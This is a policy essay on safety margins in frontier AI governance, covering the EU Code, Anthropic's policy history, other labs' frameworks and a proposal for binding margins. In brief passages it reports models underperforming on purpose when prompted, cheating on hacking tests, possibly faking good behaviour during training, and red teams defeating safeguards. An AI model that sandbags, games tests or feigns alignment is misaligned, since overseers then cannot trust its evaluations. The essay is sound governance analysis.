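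The company must explain its decision in a report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report must include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still submit an interim version covering the margins by the original deadline. The office can therefore question a thin margin, but the Code doesn't require its approval for release.

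The Code also makes it harder for a company to change its criteria after seeing a disappointing result. The company must confirm its framework, including the tiers, at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It can revise the framework later, but it must record how and why and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once set a numerical safety margin. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, included a "6× buffer" below its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it had committed to stronger safeguards. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model would stay below the threshold even if the company scaled up its training sixfold.

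Anthropic measured scale in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses three times the computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate of growth per year, a sixfold buffer would last

log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years,

or about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the same buffer would last only five months. The faster the technology improves, the less time a fixed buffer gives the company to prepare.

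Anthropic stopped specifying a number for the buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing models was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted on its page of policy updates that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk because models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

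This reasoning is only partly convincing. If nobody can predict how quickly a model will approach a threshold, that is a reason to stay further away from it. But a sixfold buffer protects people only if tests can show that it exists, and at Davis-Besse the NRC took reassurance from a margin that nobody had measured.

The 2024 policy replaced the number with a requirement that the company make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on it, but "sufficiently" was as open to interpretation as the NRC's "sufficient".

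### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect that July, separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about these constraints was on balance better than commitments the company would not follow.

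Anthropic's current policy has no numerical buffer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already create. The extra approval makes the argument harder to use, but it doesn't require risk to stay any distance from a threshold.

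Anthropic has made a firmer commitment for when it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic can also act before a model reaches a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than an earlier one. This worked like a margin, because the company did some of the work associated with the threshold while still believing the model was below it.

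Anthropic now considers the threshold met if it sees AI doubling the pace of AI progress, or expects it to, with still greater acceleration likely to follow. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a November 2026 filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document published a day earlier said that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

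Acting on a forecast gives the company more time, but how much depends on the forecast. Meeting the threshold doesn't stop development by itself. Anthropic's plans for this stage include logging all critical AI development work, testing its safeguards more thoroughly and getting outside review of its risk reports.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In late 2025, OpenAI was using the second version of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind was using version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). These dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins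 because dangerous abilities could emerge unexpectedly. In their main findings, they do not report that either OpenAI or Google DeepMind states the size of a safety margin.

OpenAI set one of the few numerical thresholds for AI that speeds up its own development. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. The company could have added a buffer by acting when the time had halved. OpenAI also had two levels, "High" and "Critical", that triggered different responses. Safeguards introduced at "High" can provide some margin before "Critical" if the levels are far enough apart.

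Google DeepMind mostly used a single level for each risk. It described these levels as bringing a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define the terms. A company can't measure how far a model is below a threshold if it can't tell exactly where the threshold is.

It is also unclear who could waive a margin at many of these companies. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who made the final decision. Companies with that much discretion would rarely need a formal waiver.

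All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a firm numerical standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass them succeed.

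The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Anthropic scored highest but has since rewritten its policy. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company could be more careful in practice, or less. They also involve judgment, and the researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped one of the twelve companies write its framework.

### Limits on ability instead of limits on risk

The low scores on risk tolerance reflect a more basic difference between AI and older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares how the two decide what risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. AI companies most often use capability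 thresholds instead, which limit how capable a model can be before the company adds safeguards. Setting these thresholds doesn't involve estimating how likely the model is to cause harm.

The NRC added its margin test to a numerical limit on risk. AI companies generally have no such limit, so there is no acceptable risk figure for a margin requirement to be independent of. A capability threshold is already somewhat like a deterministic requirement, because it applies no matter how unlikely the company thinks a disaster is.

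The weakness of capability thresholds is that the same ability can pose very different risks. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus poses a much greater risk if 50 million people can use it than if only 50 vetted researchers can, but it reaches the threshold either way. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when companies don't tie them to specific ways that harm could occur.

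They also warn about marginal risk, because each company can choose its own baseline. If every new model adds 10 percent to the risk posed by the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten models the risk is

1.1¹⁰ = 2.6

times what it was at the start. The NRC tracks the cumulative effect of changes at a plant to catch this kind of drift. AI developers would need a shared, fixed baseline to do the same.

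### Testing the upper end of the estimate

Even a good test of a model gives an uncertain result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, discusses how to compare such a result with a threshold, focusing on "uplift", the amount by which a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. A developer can check that the average uplift is below the threshold or, more strictly, that the upper end of the confidence interval is too.

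Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 percentage points. In a study, 30 percent of the people who use the model complete the task, compared with 18 percent of those who use only the internet. The uplift is 12 points. With n people in each group, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is about

0.12 + 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/n + 0.18 × 0.82/n)

| People in each group | Average uplift | Upper end of the interval | Average below 20 points? | Upper end below 20 points? |
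|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 29 points | Yes | No |
| 400 | 12 points | 18 points | Yes | Yes |

The small study passes the test based on the average but fails the stricter one. Raman and colleagues say that an interval overlapping the threshold should prompt further work with a larger sample. This gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since a company with little data can't pass just because its average looks good.

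But the interval covers only the uncertainty from the sample size. If the participants were less skilled than real attackers, or the testers gave them poor instructions on using the model, the average and the upper end would both be too low. Recruiting 400 people with the same weaknesses would make the result look more reliable without correcting the error. The Kori margins had a similar flaw.

Some of the report's other recommendations would protect against more of these mistakes. For models that anyone can download, the report suggests setting the threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert. If experts score 80 percent on a test, the threshold might be 40 percent. The large gap could absorb errors from weak testing as well as small samples, although a model that scores 40 percent isn't necessarily half as dangerous as one that scores 80 percent.

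They also recommend checking a model against some thresholds as if it had no safeguards, because people can often get around them. This would prevent a company from offsetting a dangerous ability with an optimistic estimate of how well its filters work.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws on company frameworks, but neither prescribes a margin. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

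New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The act doesn't appear to require a safety margin either.

These laws could make a margin binding if a company chose to write one into its framework, but they could also discourage companies from doing so. If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, Anthropic's admission that some of its tests were not designed to establish its sixfold buffer might have exposed it to a fine. A company that had promised only an "appropriate" distance would have been much less likely to be fined.

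### Which provisions are independent?

Few of these provisions are independent of the risk estimate:

| Provision | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code's safety margin | Adjustment to an estimate | The company chooses the size, based on its own view of the uncertainty |
| Anthropic's sixfold buffer (2023–24) | Independent requirement, but self-imposed | A low risk estimate could not replace it, but Anthropic could remove it |
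| Anthropic's current policy | Statement of intent | It sets no distance from a threshold, and its firmest promises depend on competitors |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks | Statement of intent | The companies have wide discretion and no buffer of a stated size |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None of the three | They require companies to publish frameworks but don't prescribe a margin |
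| Upper-end test in Raman and colleagues | Adjustment to an estimate | It allows only for uncertainty that the study can measure |
| Halfway threshold in Raman and colleagues | Independent requirement, if a regulator adopted it | The distance stays the same however low the estimated risk is |

The European clause is the hardest to classify because the duty to have a margin is independent of the risk estimate but the margin's size is not. A company that has signed the Code must include a margin even if it thinks the risk is very low, but it can justify a very small one if it is confident in its tests and safeguards. The companies that most overestimate their own methods would then have the least protection against being wrong.

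## Should AI governance require margins that estimates cannot waive?

A regulator could correct this weakness by setting the size of the margin and refusing to reduce it for developers with low risk estimates. It would first have to decide what should count as load and capacity.

AI researchers rarely use those two words, but they measure things that could fill the same roles. They compare a model's ability with a dangerous level, and the effort an attacker will make with the effort a safeguard can withstand. A regulator could also count how many safeguards can fail before anyone is harmed.

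### Ability and the dangerous level

The European Code's tiers already compare a model's ability with a limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how companies in practice choose a buffer, in computing power or months, and then a test result that should mean the model is still that far from the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and also within a margin of it, so that developers can see a model getting close.

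A model's score depends on how developers test it. A model usually works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and decides when it should retry or stop. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), changing only the scaffold raised one model's score on a test of general assistant tasks from 56 to 84 percent. Repeating a test with identical settings can also change the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a model solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks on one run and 13 on the next.

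Reactor engineers also have uncertain measurements, but the temperature of the fuel doesn't depend on their skill. A model's best score so far shows only that it can do at least that well, and a more skilled tester might get a higher one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it may generally underestimate models' peak abilities. It also found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, although it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so scores can also overstate what a model can do.

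The comparison with engineering is weakest on the capacity side. Engineers can heat a piece of cladding until it breaks, but testers can't find the level at which AI becomes dangerous by letting a model cause a disaster, so they use substitutes. For example, instead of checking whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, they might check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. Stelling and colleagues quote a company policy that describes the exact threshold for some abilities that could pose serious risks as "not clear at present".

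### Attacker effort and safeguard strength

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure the strength of these safeguards in hours. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose job is to get past the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how far each member gets in a given time. The developer adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans, then compares the result with an estimate of how long a novice would keep trying.

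Comparing how long attackers persist (the load) with how long safeguards hold (the capacity) is the closest match to engineering, because both are measured in hours. Suppose the safeguards hold for 300 hours and only one attacker in a hundred would persist for more than 100 hours. The safeguards then have a safety factor of at least 3 against the other 99 attackers.

Developers can measure the 300 hours fairly directly, but the results vary widely. For some kinds of request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat two models released six months apart, and it found weaknesses in every system it tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures effort in dollars, reports a spread of more than a hundredfold among four models and adds that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". The 100 hours is much harder to estimate because nobody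 can ask future terrorists how long they would keep trying, so Clymer and colleagues rely partly on experts' judgments.

A safeguard can also lose its strength suddenly. If an attacker takes 300 hours to find a way through and posts it online, the next attacker may need only ten minutes, whereas a steel vessel doesn't weaken because someone broke a similar one elsewhere. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that attackers also learn from failure. A hundred failed attempts can therefore make the next one more likely to succeed.

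Clymer and colleagues respond to this with a margin of time. The developer keeps testing after release and must act before the risk it forecasts for a month ahead reaches the limit. They call the month "an arbitrary stand-in" for however long a developer would need to notice a problem and fix it.

### The number of safeguards that can fail

If a developer has five safeguards and any one of them is enough, four can fail without harm. This is closer to defense in depth than to a margin, and it has the same weakness as Plant B, where one overheated room stopped all three pumps.

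In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate how often ten safeguards would all fail together. If each fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, the figure is 1 in 10, and nine of them add no protection. Even a small overlap loses most of the benefit, as with the diesel generators' shared fuel. If one cause disables all ten safeguards 1 percent of the time, they fail together about once in 100 times.

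Dung and Mai also assessed seven methods of making models behave safely against seven conditions that might make those methods fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model learning early in training to fake good behavior. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable, which would make one model a poor check on another.

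A developer can measure some of this overlap by running the same attacks against each safeguard. If two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and their failures are independent, both will miss about 1 percent. If tests show that both miss the same 6 percent, the second filter adds much less protection than it seems to. But the tests cover only attacks that someone has thought of, and attackers look for a single trick that defeats every layer, whereas pumps fail together only by accident.

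### A model that passes one test and fails the other

The figures in this example are invented. A developer estimates that its new model has a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000. The model scores 45 percent on a test of a dangerous skill, and the regulator has set the danger level at 50 percent. When two competent teams test the same model, their scores differ by 10 points on average.

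The model's estimated risk is a tenth of the limit, so it meets the risk target. But the regulator also requires a model to stay below the danger level by at least the average difference between teams, which makes 40 the highest passing score. The model scores 45, so it fails no matter how low its risk estimate is.

A 10-point difference is realistic. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a software engineering test with one scaffold and 55.4 percent with another. That test has no danger level, but if it had one at 50 percent, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether a team found the model above or below it.

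If the differences between teams follow a bell curve, an average difference of 10 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.5. We can then calculate how likely a second team would be to put the model at or above the danger level:

| First team's score | Distance below the danger level | Chance that a second team scores 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 points | 34% |
| 40 | 10 points | 21% |
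| 30 | 20 points | 6% |
| 20 | 30 points | 1% |

There is about a one in three chance that the next team would call this model dangerous. Even the required 10-point margin leaves a one in five chance, so a cautious regulator might want 20 points.

The same doubt affects the risk estimate. Suppose the developer's 1 in a million assumes that the model is below the danger level, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were above. By the formula for flawed estimates, a 9 percent chance of being above brings the total almost exactly to the regulator's limit:

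0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.91 × 0.000001 = 0.0000099

The developer therefore has to be about 91 percent sure that the model is below the danger level, which is hard to justify when another team might well disagree. The developer could include this doubt in its estimate and report a higher risk, but the regulator would have to trust it to do so, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is itself a guess.

### The case for a binding margin

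Analysts who estimate a reactor's risk can draw on decades of data on pump and valve failures. AI developers have little comparable data, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it is scarcest for the rare, severe events that matter most. The models are also so general that nobody can list all the ways they might cause harm. An estimate of 1 in a million for an AI catastrophe is therefore mostly expert judgment, and omitted scenarios make it too low.

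Touzet and colleagues want developers to estimate risk but don't think estimates are enough. They reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic methods with deterministic ones. Deterministic aviation rules, for example, require that an airliner be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. They argue that AI needs a similar mixture.

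A close precedent for a margin that nobody can waive on the basis of an estimate is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight. The Navy certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence from observations, measurements or tests. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them. Different people also control the design, materials and construction so that they can check each other's work.

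AI developers mostly check their own work, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in a low risk estimate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI's promoters have been able to substitute weaker thresholds that nobody can verify because society has never settled how much AI risk it will accept. In American aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for, which suggests that requests alone aren't enough.

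The case for margins that estimates cannot waive is stronger if safety methods tend to fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that, in that case, companies should develop and release potentially catastrophic systems more cautiously. A margin on ability then seems especially useful, because a model that can't do something dangerous remains safe in that respect even if every filter fails.

### The case against

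Touzet and colleagues also make much of the case against such a requirement. They think traditional deterministic analysis is unworkable for today's AI because nobody can write a stable list of accidents, models can find ways around safety rules, and some of the worst outcomes are impossible to test directly. They want more research into systems that developers can prove safe. Their argument doesn't rule out a margin, which requires less than proof, but it means that passing the test would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a reactor.

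SUBSAFE is also an imperfect precedent for AI, because submarine engineers do use probabilistic methods when a technology is new and has no test record, as they did for fires in lithium-ion batteries. Most of AI's dangerous abilities are new in the same way.

The lack of an agreed danger level is a serious practical problem. Raman and colleagues' threshold for downloadable models, for example, is halfway to expert level. Experts scored 38 percent on a set of open-ended biology questions in AISI's tests, so the threshold would be 19 percent. AISI reports that models already scored about 23 percent in 2022, and that the best models scored about 61 percent in 2025. A regulator who applied the threshold to this test would have to ban models that have been in use for years, most of them presumably harmless. The regulator would need a harder test, closer to real laboratory work, or a margin on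 the safeguards instead.

Critics can also call the size of any margin arbitrary. The 10-point margin in the example was at least based on a record of how much testers disagree. Raman and colleagues argue that waiting for certainty is dangerous, so thresholds should be "good, not perfect". But 10 points on an easy test may mean a much smaller difference in danger than 10 points on a hard one, so a regulator would have to set the margin separately for each test.

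Fast progress can use up a margin before anyone reacts, as the arithmetic of Anthropic's sixfold buffer showed. In 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By 2026, AISI reported a doubling every few months, with recent models ahead of the earlier trend. Speed matters most for a margin meant to give warning during training. It matters less for release decisions, because testers examine the finished model, and a model that has made a sudden jump in capability fails the test. Even then, people may build better scaffolds after the release, making the model more capable than it was when tested.

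When a score determines whether a product can launch, the developer has a reason to test the product badly. A company with the model in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* could report a score of 56 percent, and its customers could later find that the same model can reach 84 percent.

Margins also delay useful systems. Suppose another model has a true level of 35 percent, well below the danger level. On the assumptions behind the table, a single test would put it above 40 percent about 29 percent of the time, so it would often fail the 10-point requirement by chance. It would fail a 20-point requirement about 71 percent of the time. Dung and Mai call the burden of making a system safe a "safety tax" and warn that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. Their extreme example is a rule allowing only models no more capable than those of 2010, which would be safe but which hardly anyone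 would follow.

These are good reasons to doubt the size of a margin and the quality of the tests, but weaker reasons to rely on the developer's estimate instead. That estimate depends on the same tests, and on further guesses about attackers and safeguards.

### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator who wanted a binding requirement could write it in at least three ways, which lead to different results for the model that scored 45 percent:

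| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Absolute floor: no model may score above 40 | The developer can't release the model |
| Margin with an outside waiver: an independent body may accept less than 10 points on new evidence | The developer can't release the model unless better tests justify an exception |
| No exclusive reliance on one safeguard | The developer can release the model with a second protection that would be strong enough if the model were dangerous |

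An absolute floor is the hardest kind of margin to argue away. To enforce it, the regulator needs a fixed testing procedure, questions that developers haven't seen, testers who don't work for the developer, and a penalty for releasing a model that fails. But a fixed procedure goes out of date quickly. AISI found that letting models use more computing power during a test changes their measured ability, so a floor based on an old cap on computing spending could pass a model that is dangerous when used by someone with a larger budget.

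Very strict standards may also be impossible to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single large AI project should have to show that its risks are acceptably low, but admits that a watertight case may not be possible before training very advanced models. If it is not possible, a regulator who enforced the requirement literally would have to stop the project. That may be the right result for the worst risks, but a legislature should choose it deliberately.

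If an outside body can waive a margin, the requirement can adapt as tests improve. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same model with several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. Suppose such procedures reduce the average difference between teams from 10 points to 2. At a score of 45, the chance that a second team reaches 50 is then about 2 percent, lower than the 6 percent that a 20-point margin gave with the old tests. The outside body could reasonably approve the model without using the developer's estimate of 1 in a million.

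This rule needs an institution that mostly doesn't exist yet. The institution would need the power to block a release, access to models beforehand, and enough staff to repeat the important tests. It should use the highest score from any realistic scaffold, since attackers will use whatever works best. It also needs a written list of what counts as new evidence and a duty to publish its reasons. Otherwise it could grant a waiver that nobody can explain afterward, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. Testing teams that all use the same methods may also agree on a wrong result.

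A ban on exclusive reliance would resemble the NRC's single-feature rule for new reactors. The developer in the example relies only on the model's lack of skill. To comply, it would have to add protections such as filters and monitoring, and show that they would hold even if the true score were 55. The regulator could enforce this by having testers switch off each protection in turn and attack what remains. The regulator would also need to set a minimum strength for the second protection, and to count two filters built on the same model as one unless tests show that they fail separately.

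Of the three, the ban could probably start soonest, because no one has to agree on exactly where danger begins. A regulator could then add waivable margins for each skill as different teams' scores for it converge.

The ban works poorly for models that anyone can download. Users can remove the built-in safeguards with further training, and the developer can't monitor the model or take it back. For those models, almost the only protection a regulator can require is a margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, and that margin has to be large enough on the day of release.
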